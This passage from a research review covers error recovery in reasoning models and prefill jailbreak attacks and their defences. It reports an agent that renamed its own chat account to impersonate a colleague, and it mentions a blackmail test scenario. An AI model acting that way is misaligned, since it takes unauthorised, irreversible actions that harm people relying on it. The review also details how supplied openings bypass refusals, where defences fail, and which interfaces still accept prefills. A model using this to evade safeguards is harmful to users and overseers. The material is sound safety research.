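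Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models continued in this confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they wrote afterwards. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, and it shortened the reasoning in seven of the nine models. Loss of content may explain part of the fall in accuracy. The researchers had another model compare samples of the paraphrases with the originals, and it judged 7% of those in mathematics and 8% of those in logic not equivalent.

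Adding "Wait" is the more direct test, because it changes nothing else. It helped a great deal when a model was about to follow another topic, but it helped by less than one point after a wrong step. Most models already recovered from wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement. A similar phrase helped much more in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, where models recovered poorly from flawed solutions.

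Models can recover from an error without correcting it in writing. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the right final answer even when an inserted error has corrupted their written reasoning. The share of sentences that express doubt therefore probably underestimates how often a model overcomes an error.

### Early position or important content

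Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, help to reconcile these results by testing the same kind of distraction with and without some of the model's own reasoning before it. For 15 open-weight models, they kept the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the model's original chain of thought and replaced the rest with part of a chain about a different question. At 0%, none of the model's own reasoning came before the distraction, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

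All 15 models had solved the 200 mathematics problems in all eight attempts, so the problems were at least as easy for them as those in the experiment by von Recum and colleagues. The first row of the table shows the average share of correct answers. For the second row, Li and Goyal repeated the test but always kept the first paragraph of the original chain.

| Reasoning kept before the distraction | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
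|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 55.9% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| First paragraph always kept | 84.5% | 87.4% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 78.7% |

In the original test, a distraction at the very start of the reasoning did much more harm than one 20% of the way through, and after that the position made little difference. The first paragraph usually just restates the question, and keeping it reduced the gap between 0% and 20% from 21 points to 3. Distractions at the start therefore did more harm mostly because this restatement was lost, even though the question was still in the prompt.

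In the second test, scores also rose by 9 to 11 points at 20%, 40% and 60%, where the first paragraph should already have been in place, so some other difference between the two tests must have contributed. Subtracting this general rise from the 29-point gain at the start leaves about 18 points for the restatement, which is still most of the original gap.

The end of a chain can also look decisive because of what it contains. *The Last Word Often Wins* corrupted the last third of worked GSM8K solutions and had Qwen2.5-3B read them and answer. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when the researcher removed that line. The pattern reversed in synthetic problems whose early steps define the quantities and whose last steps never state the answer, where corrupting the first third lowered accuracy by 77 points.

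The same paper gave models correct reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in 1%. This makes it hard to attribute the fall to 28.5% to position, because Liao and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and altered the answer itself. They placed the altered summary only at the start, and models that simply copy stated results could have shown the same fall wherever it was placed.

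Recovery also depends on the difficulty of the problem. Li and Goyal tested a wider set of problems and found that Qwen3-8B recovered from distractions in 78% of cases on problems it normally solved in all eight attempts, but in 45% on those it solved only once. Von Recum and colleagues used only solvable problems, which therefore favours recovery. This restriction also isolates the effect of the alteration, because it excludes problems the model would have failed anyway.

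Doubling the length of the distraction lowered average recovery across the 15 models only from 51% to 47%. Text from other models was about as distracting as text from the same model. A complete solution with a wrong answer is a different kind of change, because it gives the model an answer it could adopt.

A model has more text left in which to correct an early error, but a late error often comes after the model has worked out most of the solution, which can also help it recover. High recovery from errors 80% or 90% of the way through the reasoning may occur partly because the correct result was already in the context.

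A response that ends up wrong can sometimes still be recovered early on. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at AIME 2026 problems, cut each one off at ten different points, and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the examples it shows, continuations from early points often succeeded, then the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. Some decline is inevitable because the attempts were chosen for having failed, but its timing shows that these failures were not already determined at the start.

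The experiments suggest that an error's early position does limited harm by itself. Early text matters more when it restates the task, sets the plan or supplies a result that the model will reuse. This fits the finding by Bogdan and colleagues that planning sentences have more influence than calculations. It also fits the observation that some deleted ideas tend to return.

### Larger and more recent models

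Larger models are usually better at correcting errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted five kinds of disturbance into the reasoning of 13 models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. Arithmetic errors reduced the small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, and this loss shrank strongly with size. Unit conversion errors still lowered mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%. Superfluous steps lowered accuracy by at most 6%, even in the smallest models.

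Size helps less reliably when the model has to abandon an irrelevant line of thought. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant reasoning chain, their smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as their largest. In Li and Goyal's tests, AM-Thinking-32B had the best scores on ordinary mathematics benchmarks but recovered from only 33% of distractions, while Qwen3-1.7B recovered from 98%.

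Training seems to account for part of this. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct responses by AM-Thinking-32B, and these models inherited its poor recovery even though the training data contained no wrong answers. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery by 15 to 29 points, probably because it lets a model generate failed attempts and rewards it for recovering, whereas the correct responses showed it few failures. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains recovery directly by starting attempts from the beginnings of wrong responses.

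These experiments need access to the model's reasoning, so they mostly use open-weight models, many released in 2025 or earlier. Liao and colleagues also tested closed models, but they had to put the faulty first step in the user's message, where a model may treat it as part of the question. Little is therefore known about how well the strongest current models recover from errors placed inside their own reasoning.

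### Agents and actions that cannot be undone

Agents provide some evidence of how newer models handle errors that nobody inserted. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded attempts at computer and web tasks. The agents corrected 54.8% of the errors in computer tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks, typically within two or three steps, though corrections could take up to 78.

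On computer tasks where all three underlying models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 44% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%. Correcting only some errors seldom helped. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they corrected every error, 18% when they corrected only some and 21% when they corrected none.

Duan and colleagues also report that agents recovered from 76% of later errors when they had already corrected one of the same type, but from 48% when the earlier error was of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what worked. But some types of error are easier to correct than others, and an agent that has corrected an easy type of error once would probably correct it again without having learned anything.

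Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The error that led to failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. These figures don't measure how often agents recover from errors, because the sample excludes runs that succeeded after an agent corrected one.

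Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A model needs only extra tokens to contradict an earlier sentence in its chain of thought, but this agent had already changed an account and sent a message. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action can limit later corrections, so the harm it does includes everything that follows from it.

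Returning the agent to an earlier state is often not enough to correct an error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves matching copies of the agent's context and its environment, so that both can be restored. After going back, the agent keeps information from the failed attempt, so it need not repeat the same plan. The system can restore only an environment that it controls, so it cannot undo a message that someone else has already received.

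## Attacks that fix the opening of a response

Safety-trained models usually refuse a harmful request in their first few words, and the rest of the response follows from that opening. In a prefill attack, an attacker writes the opening so that the model appears to have already agreed, and the model continues from there. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model then complies with.

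In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced this weakness to safety training. They compared Llama-2 and Gemma models with and without safety training, using the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at each position. Safety training had mainly changed the predictions for the first few tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment. This also helps explain why further training, even on harmless data, can make a model stop refusing, since only a few predictions have to change.

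### Why safety training changes mainly the opening

A response that begins with a refusal will usually continue as one, so training can make a model refuse by changing the opening alone. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 5% of the time before safety training and 99% of the time afterwards. The KL divergence between the new and old openings is

0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.05) + 0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.95) ≈ 2.9

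The divergence between whole responses is the sum of the average divergences at each position, so if the model's later predictions stay the same, the opening accounts for all 2.9 nats.

Now suppose that the model gives a harmful answer 95% of the time after a compliant opening. When it writes its own opening, it gives a harmful answer to about 1% of requests (0.01 × 0.95). When an attacker supplies the compliant opening, the rate is 95%. A safety test that samples only the model's own responses would measure the 1% rate.

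Ordinary sampling rarely produces such a large shift. The limit derived earlier for single tokens implies that an opening the model would choose 1% of the time can change the chance of a harmful answer by up to 99 percentage points.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* explains the same pattern through training. Next-token prediction tends to keep a response consistent with the text so far, and this tendency can concentrate the updates from safety training on the early tokens.

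*Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* found that short insertions at any step of a response, not just the opening, can substantially alter how safely the model behaves afterwards. It treats shallow safety alignment as a special case of this broader problem.

### How much of an opening it takes

Li, Karan and Chen measured how quickly a supplied opening takes effect. They started Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses with longer and longer parts of one short agreeing phrase and used a separate model to judge the responses. The chance of a harmful response jumped after only a few tokens.

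This fits their theory of critical windows, in which safe and harmful responses form two groups. The groups differ almost from the first token, because safe responses open with a refusal. The result is more informative than their test with five blanks, since an agreeing phrase contains nothing harmful. But the result comes from one phrase and one model, so it does not show how many tokens an attack needs in general.

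Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that all 50 open-weight models they tested were vulnerable to these attacks, and that larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) tested three reasoning models through their developers' interfaces and found maximum attack success rates of 99% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 76% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

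### Where refusal fails inside the model

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for where refusal fails inside four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Normally, three refused at least 98% of harmful requests and the fourth refused 63%. When the response began with a short compliant opening, none refused more than 5%.

Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state at the last token of the request. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. In each model, requests on which the attack succeeded had an average harm score between 0.91 and 0.98 out of 1, about as high as for requests the model normally refused.

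Part of this result was inevitable, as Kwon points out, because the probe reads the request before the supplied opening begins, and later tokens cannot alter earlier hidden states. But the experiment does show that a model can represent a request as clearly harmful and still comply.

With a weaker opening, one model refused 41 requests and complied with 29, which allowed a more useful comparison. In a random pair of one refused and one accepted request, the refused request had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Refusal was therefore somewhat more likely when the harm score was higher, but the sample was small.

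To locate the failure, Kwon strengthened the harm signal at different positions during the attack by adding the direction in the hidden states that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The table shows how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model then refused.

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole response | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
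| First position only | 9% |

The "halves" are very short because the whole response is only the supplied opening and 18 generated tokens. The first half is the opening plus about seven of those tokens. Adding the signal only to generated tokens restored refusal in at most 3% of cases, so the change had to include the supplied opening.

Some other interventions restored refusal simply by disrupting the response. When Kwon replaced the hidden state at the start of the response with an average state from harmful requests, the model refused every time. But an average state from harmless requests had the same effect. In a stricter test, the harm signal restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size.

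Kwon got better results with a richer signal, the average difference between the model's hidden states when it refused normally and when it continued from a compliant opening. Adding this difference to the early generated tokens raised refusal on new requests from almost zero to 74%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. On harmless requests, refusal rose by only six percentage points.

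To test how the opening keeps its influence, Kwon then prevented the first nine generation steps from attending to it. Refusal rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of responses with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other text had almost no effect.

The same intervention reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in the base model, which had no safety training and therefore no trained refusal for the opening to suppress. Most of the opening's influence therefore seems to come from the general tendency to continue existing text. Safety training mainly affects what the model does once that influence weakens. The base-model result also held at 7 billion parameters, but blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals in the safety-trained model of that size.

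### What this means for safety classifiers

These results favour a classifier that reads only the request. A supplied opening cannot affect it, because its input is the same with and without the attack. Kwon's probe flagged every attacked request and raised no false alarms on ordinary instructions.

The probe was much less reliable on other text. Harmful requests from a different collection scored 0.49 on average, just below the 0.5 threshold, and the probe flagged 12% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. An attacker who rewords or encodes the request can also change what the classifier reads. Developers already place classifiers at this point, so Kwon's contribution is to explain why the position helps against prefill attacks.

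Struppek and colleagues note that people who run open-weight models on their own hardware can disable external filters, such as a separate classifier, so those models have to rely mainly on safeguards in the weights.

### Training models to recover

One safeguard of this kind is to train the model on responses that start with harmful content and then switch to a refusal. Qi and colleagues report that extending safety training beyond the first few tokens made models more robust to some common attacks. They also designed a training objective that limits how much the first tokens can change, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to remove refusals.

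Li, Karan and Chen explain why corrections help. Without them, a compliant opening is strong evidence that the response belongs to the harmful group. After training on corrections, some responses with the same opening end safely, so the opening is weaker evidence of harm. In the earlier example, lowering the chance of a harmful continuation from 95% to 5% would lower the attack success rate by the same amount. The theory does not predict whether a correction learned after a short opening will also work after a long one.

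Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tested this with short openings and with 500-token openings that already contained part of a harmful answer. They compared recovery training with three other defences:

- Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful text.
- *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) repeatedly inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, where its internal assessment of harm is much easier to read than in the generated text. The version tested here uses a trained classifier to read it every 25 tokens.
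- J-Anchor, their own method, changes the model's hidden states during generation to strengthen refusal.

The table shows attack success rates on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The "harmless refused" columns show how often the model, without a supplied opening, refused 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B: short opening | Llama-3.1-8B: 500 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless refused | Qwen3.5-4B: short opening | Qwen3.5-4B: 500 tokens | Qwen3.5-4B: harmless refused |
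|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 90.4% | 7.6% | 77.3% | 91.7% | 6.0% |
| Recovery training | 0.3% | 60.1% | 10.0% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.9% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 6.4% |

Recovery training almost eliminated successful attacks with short openings, but it did not reliably protect against long ones. Across three sets of requests, attacks with 500-token openings still succeeded 56% to 66% of the time on Llama and 4% to 18% on Qwen. Circuit Breakers, which also trains the model's weights, held up much better on Llama, so not all defences that change the weights fail this way. Prateek Mittal, who co-wrote the original work on shallow safety, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety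 training is necessary but not sufficient.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes extending the effect of training by teaching safe behaviour in stages. Across three models, the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0 with this method, compared with 3.3 with standard preference training. The paper links this increase to better resistance to prefill attacks. But its measurements stop at position 128, so they do not show whether the effect would last through a 500-token opening.

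Qwen's high refusal rate on harmless questions under Any-Depth Alignment depends on which model judges the responses. With a different judge, the rate was 4.8% instead of 40.8%, compared with 6.8% for J-Anchor. Any-Depth Alignment still lowered Qwen's accuracy on two sets of 100 mathematics problems, from 94% to 86% and from 92% to 80%.

### How J-Anchor strengthens refusal

Yang, Zhao and Li based J-Anchor on how two internal signals change during an attack. They measured both with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a hidden state makes more likely later in the response. One signal tracks words associated with refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the other tracks words associated with harm. Both are measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless text.

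They tracked 572 attacks that supplied a short opening for Llama-3.1-8B's response. In the 383 successful attacks, the refusal score fell from 1.57 to 0.72 over the supplied opening, while the harm score fell only from 1.55 to 1.30. In the unsuccessful attacks, the refusal score ended at 1.66. This association does not show that a weak refusal signal causes compliance, because a signal based on refusal words will naturally be low when the model is about to comply.

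The harm score just before the opening was higher in successful attacks (3.80) than in failed ones (3.38). Kwon's experiment with a weaker opening found the opposite. The strength of the harm signal therefore does not reliably predict whether a model will resist.

J-Anchor reads both signals just before the response begins and uses them to set a target for refusal:

target = ρ × max(r, h)

Here r is the refusal score, h is the harm score and ρ is a multiplier of 2 or 3, depending on the model. While the model processes the supplied opening, J-Anchor adds enough refusal signal at each token to reach the target. It then intervenes during the rest of the response only when the signal falls below its original level r. J-Anchor applies both steps separately to each of several directions associated with refusal.

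The multiplier sets the target well above the original level, although Yang, Zhao and Li describe the intervention as restoring refusal. Llama's average harm score is 3.80, so a multiplier of 3 gives a target of 11.4. Before the opening, the refusal score averaged only 3.55 even in the attacks that failed.

The method depends on the harm signal. When Yang, Zhao and Li removed it from the target, the success rate of 500-token openings on Llama rose from 0.3% to 44.4%. This result supports Kwon's view that the model contains useful information about harm that its response does not reflect.

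Across four models and three sets of requests, J-Anchor reduced the success rate of short openings from 54–89% to at most 5%, and that of 500-token openings from 82–94% to at most 11.5%. Random changes were much less effective in three of the models, but in Gemma 4 E4B they reduced attack success to 0.3%, so almost any disturbance of that kind may be enough to interrupt the harmful continuation.

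J-Anchor increased the refusal rate for harmless requests by at most 5.3 percentage points on two test sets, or 8.7 points according to the second judge. Accuracy on mathematics problems stayed within about three points of the original. To avoid unnecessary changes, J-Anchor intervenes only when the refusal score or the harm score is high enough before the response begins. Without this gate, Qwen's accuracy on 100 MATH500 problems fell from 87% to 43%.

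The gate is also a point of failure. In another experiment, an attacker adapted its messages over several turns before supplying a 500-token opening. J-Anchor reduced harmful responses from 89 to 14 in 100 conversations. Thirteen of those 14 came from the 16 conversations in which the gate never activated. The openings were not designed to defeat J-Anchor, so an attacker who knows how the defence works might do better.

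J-Anchor needs access to the model's hidden states throughout generation. A company can run it on its own servers, but someone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

### Recognising or rejecting supplied text

A model could also resist by recognising that it did not write the opening, an ability called prefill awareness. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found this ability to be inconsistent and shallow across models but emerging in recent Claude models. Brůna and colleagues cite this paper and suggest the ability may help explain Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance. Their experiment did not test whether the model noticed the supplied text, so stronger safety training could also be responsible.

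A separate detector can look for text that the model was unlikely to write. Li, Karan and Chen tested several detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%. Flagging responses that had a low probability under the model caught 41.6% of prefill attacks. Their own method, which compared the probabilities from versions of the model with and without safety training, caught 5.1% when applied to the response. A small neural network trained on the model's internal activations caught all the prefill attacks in the test.

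Prefill awareness would complicate research on reasoning, because many experiments insert an error and measure whether the model recovers. A model that recognises the error as someone else's text may reject it more readily than an error of its own. These tests would then overstate how well the model corrects its own mistakes.

The simplest defence for a hosted model is to stop users from supplying an opening. Brůna and colleagues report that OpenAI's interfaces ignore supplied openings and that Anthropic's newer models reject them. But a provider has to block them on every interface. One company had removed the feature from its main interface, while a second interface, meant for compatibility with other software, still accepted supplied openings.

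This restriction does not affect open-weight models, because their users control all the text the model reads. It also removes a legitimate way for developers to control the format of an answer, and it prevents outside researchers from directly testing how a restricted model would behave if an attacker found another way to supply the opening of its response.

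## Whether sensitive positions explain jailbreaks and robustness failures

Rollouts show that a few positions can decide a model's answer, and prefill attacks show that a few supplied words can turn a refusal into compliance. One explanation would cover both, along with ordinary cases in which a harmless change makes a right answer wrong: in each case, the change reaches a position where the outcome is easy to alter. If this is correct, three predictions follow:

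- The same inserted text should change the outcome more often at positions that rollouts identify as sensitive than at other positions.
- Prompts that are more sensitive to small changes should be easier to jailbreak.
- Training that makes a model less sensitive should reduce both successful attacks and ordinary errors.

A study that measured sensitivity and attack success on the same trajectories would test the explanation directly, but nobody appears to have published one. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes how resampling can locate the token at which a joke turned toxic, but it does not measure any attacks. The evidence for each prediction is therefore indirect.

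### Does inserted text do more at sensitive positions?

The best support comes from an experiment that steered a model instead of inserting text. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran Forking Paths Analysis on responses by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then tried activation steering from each token of those responses. In one problem, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model had to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", and the outcome distribution moved sharply to a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked relatively well before this token and almost never after it.

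Steering continued for every token generated after the starting position, so a later start meant less steering. But that would cause a gradual decline, not a sudden drop. Across the positions in this response, steering success correlated with the probability of the correct answer (0.57, with both on logarithmic scales).

The result supports a slightly different claim from the prediction. Steering worked throughout the stretch before the fork, so its success depended on whether the answer was still undecided, not on whether the next token was the decisive one. The evidence also comes from one response by a small model, with only ten continuations per position.

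Macar and colleagues came closer to testing inserted text. In their blackmail scenario, they inserted sentences discouraging blackmail at the five positions in each response that resampling had ranked as most important. A control at random positions gave qualitatively similar results. If measured sensitivity largely determined the effect of inserted text, the sentences should have had noticeably less effect at random positions. But the control was meant to compare kinds of sentence, and they give no estimate of the difference between positions.

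The experiments that inserted wrong steps and distractions into reasoning chose positions by how far through the response they came, not by measured sensitivity, so they do not establish whether sensitive positions explain jailbreaks and robustness failures. The evidence is weak and mixed, with one steering example supporting this explanation and one rough comparison against it.

### Are more sensitive prompts easier to jailbreak?

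The comparison of numerical instability on harmful and factual prompts gave opposite results in two models and involved no attacks. A study of attacks that try many random variations of a refused prompt is a better source on jailbreaks.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) separates two sources of chance in such attacks. Some variations happen to weaken refusal more than others, and for any one variation, some sampled responses comply while others refuse. Suppose that one variation in ten gives a 20% chance of compliance and the rest give none. Sampling one response to each of 100 variations will then produce at least one compliant response 87% of the time. Sampling 100 responses to a single variation will do so only 10% of the time, because there is a 90% chance that the variation never produces compliance.

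Biroli's formula for the chance that a response to one variation is unsafe is

p = min(1, exp(−α − η/T))

where T is the sampling temperature. The barrier α belongs to the prompt and is the same for all its variations. The barrier η belongs to the variation, and its values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/β. Physicists use similar "trap models" for particles that need a random burst of thermal energy to escape over a barrier. Across prompts, α and the logarithm of β follow normal distributions, so two means, two spreads and one correlation describe a whole model.

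With N variations and M responses to each, the chance of at least one unsafe response is

ASR(N, M) = average over prompts of 1 − [average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^N

The average inside the square brackets is the chance that all M responses to a variation are safe, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N variations produce only safe responses.

Biroli fitted this formula to five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly using random noise in the embeddings of harmful prompts. The fit used five parameters and reproduced the measured success rates with an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for a fit with 800 parameters. Biroli then used fits to at most 100 variations to predict how many prompts would still resist after up to 10,000 variations. For two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while an earlier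 formula was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

The formula also predicted success at new temperatures from data at T = 1. Its errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version in which temperature affected both barriers. This supports treating one barrier as fixed and the other as one that random sampling can overcome.

However, the barriers do not measure real harm. When people reviewed the smaller Qwen model's responses, they found that only 14% of those flagged by the main automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The formula extrapolated about as well with the stricter labels, but the fitted values changed. Biroli also set the noise strength separately for each model, so the barriers don't rank the models by safety.

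Whether these results support the prediction depends on what "sensitive" means. Ignoring the cap at 1, a prompt's average success rate over its variations is

average p = exp(−α) × βT / (1 + βT)

At T = 1, a prompt with α = 1 and β = 2 has an average success rate of 25%, while a second prompt with α = 1 and β = 0.5 has an average of 12%. The success rates of the second prompt's variations differ far more in relative terms, because the standard deviation of the logarithm of p is 1/(βT), which is 0.5 for the first prompt and 2 for the second. In this model, a prompt whose success rate varies more in relative terms is harder to jailbreak, which is the opposite of the prediction.

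Alternatively, sensitivity could mean how often a random change turns a refusal into compliance. The prediction is then true by definition, because the attack success rate here measures the same thing. An informative test would measure sensitivity differently, such as by the first-divergence time on harmless prompts with similar wording, and check whether it predicts which requests are easier to jailbreak.

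A model's sensitivity to the exact characters of an attack can help a defender. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that changing enough characters in the attack text stops the attack from working. If each altered copy independently has an 80% chance of being safe, most of 11 copies will be safe about 99% of the time.

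The prediction about prompts therefore remains essentially untested. Its most easily measured form is circular, and the SmoothLLM case shows that sensitivity to small changes and vulnerability to attack do not always occur together.

### Does lower sensitivity reduce attacks and errors together?

Consistency training provides the most evidence on this question. It teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant addition as it would to the original prompt. The addition might be a role-play story around a harmful request, or a remark that the user prefers a wrong answer. Models often agree with such remarks. This failure, called sycophancy, is a clear example of a harmless change making a right answer wrong.

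Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, reduced both sycophancy and jailbreaks. One version of their method trains the model to produce the same text with and without the added text in the prompt. This lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of harmful requests. A similar procedure reduced sycophancy in all the models tested without lowering their accuracy on MMLU, which rose slightly in two models with 27 billion parameters.

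But these were separate training runs, one for each failure, so they do not show that a single reduction in sensitivity reduces both. The training against jailbreaks also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that look dangerous. Gemini answered 75.5% of them after this training, compared with 88.3% after a version that matched internal states instead of text. However, the average attack success rate was 38.1% after the internal-state version, compared with 5.7% after the text version.

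Irpan and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in a smaller experiment. While Gemma 2 2B processed a question with a misleading remark, they replaced its hidden states with those it produced for the same question without the remark. The share of responses that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%. Cancelling a perturbation's internal effect can therefore prevent the error it would have caused.

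A model can become more robust without becoming less sensitive internally. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to produce matching text for two versions of a prompt, its hidden states for the two versions moved further apart, even as sycophancy fell. The model seems to have learned to respond well despite the difference, which fits poorly with an explanation of robustness failures based on how much the trajectory is disturbed.

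In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether training against one failure reduces others. The table shows their results for Gemma-3-27B. Lower is better in every column. Sycophancy is relative to the untrained model. The prefill column shows how much more often the model complies when the start of its response is supplied. Frustration rates the model's apparent distress from 0 to 10 when a user keeps rejecting its answers.

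| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Effect of a prefill | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 52 points | 4.50 |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 34 points | 5.91 |
| Against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 34 points | 0.81 |
| Against frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 40 points | 0.54 |

Some of the benefits carried over to other kinds of failure. Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, and training against sycophancy made prefills less effective. But training against frustration raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. The effect of the training depends on which behaviour it makes consistent, as well as on how consistent the model becomes.

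The table also includes a result that is not discussed in the paper's text: training against jailbreaks left jailbreak success at 51%, slightly higher than before. The training therefore helped with sycophancy and prefills without providing general resistance to attack. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed after any of the training, so the ordinary errors those benchmarks measure did not become rarer.

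*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaks and sycophancy as failures of invariance, because the response changes with the form of the prompt even when the underlying request doesn't. This may well be right, but it could be true without any forking points. Ko and colleagues did target particular positions by training on cliff tokens, which raised accuracy, but they didn't test this training against attacks. There is therefore moderate evidence that similar training methods can reduce both kinds of failure, but no evidence that they do so by removing sensitive positions.

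### Tokens a model would choose and tokens an attacker forces

The main objection to the whole explanation is that rollouts weight each possible next token by how likely the model is to choose it, but an attacker can force tokens the model would almost never choose.

Suppose a token would raise the chance of some outcome from 1% to 95%, but the model chooses it only once in a million times. The token adds less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point to the outcome's overall probability, and a thousand rollouts would almost certainly miss it. The position looks stable, although forcing the token would nearly always change the outcome. Bigelow and colleagues considered only tokens with a probability of at least 5%, so their analysis excludes such cases.

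At most positions, rollouts rarely sample an alternative token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured next-token entropy across a million tokens of reasoning and found that it was below 0.01 for just over half of them. At that entropy, the alternatives have a combined probability of at most about 0.13%, so thirty rollouts from such a position would include any of them less than 4% of the time. Rollouts can show that the model's own behaviour is stable there, but they provide almost no evidence about what would happen after a different token.

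Text doesn't have a large effect on the outcome just because it is improbable. In the experiments by Macar and colleagues, handwritten sentences changed the plan in the next few words almost as often as sentences the model had generated at that position (65% and 67%), but they had far less effect on the final decision to blackmail. Supplying an opening that agrees to a harmful request does change the outcome, so the opening's content must matter as well as its low probability.

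Attacks also differ from random noise because they push in a chosen direction, and direction mattered even for the single displacements that Shimao and Khern-am-nuai tested. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) shifted hidden states in a direction chosen to make harmful requests appear harmless. When they did this at the tokens of written reasoning, two Llama models complied with 50% and 58% of the requests they had previously refused, while a Qwen and a Falcon model each complied with about 12%.

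The same treatment succeeded in at most 10% of cases when the models reasoned in latent tokens, hidden states that a model feeds back to itself without turning them into words. Each response had only five latent tokens, so part of the difference may come from changing fewer tokens. The experiment compares kinds of token rather than sensitive and stable positions, so it does not test whether the two Llama models had particular weak points.

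### The same words in different tokens

Splitting the same text into different tokens can separate the direction of a perturbation from any change in meaning. Llama 3 normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", and a person would see the same word either way. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, tested three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 15 factual questions and found that accuracy fell only gradually as the split moved further from the normal one.

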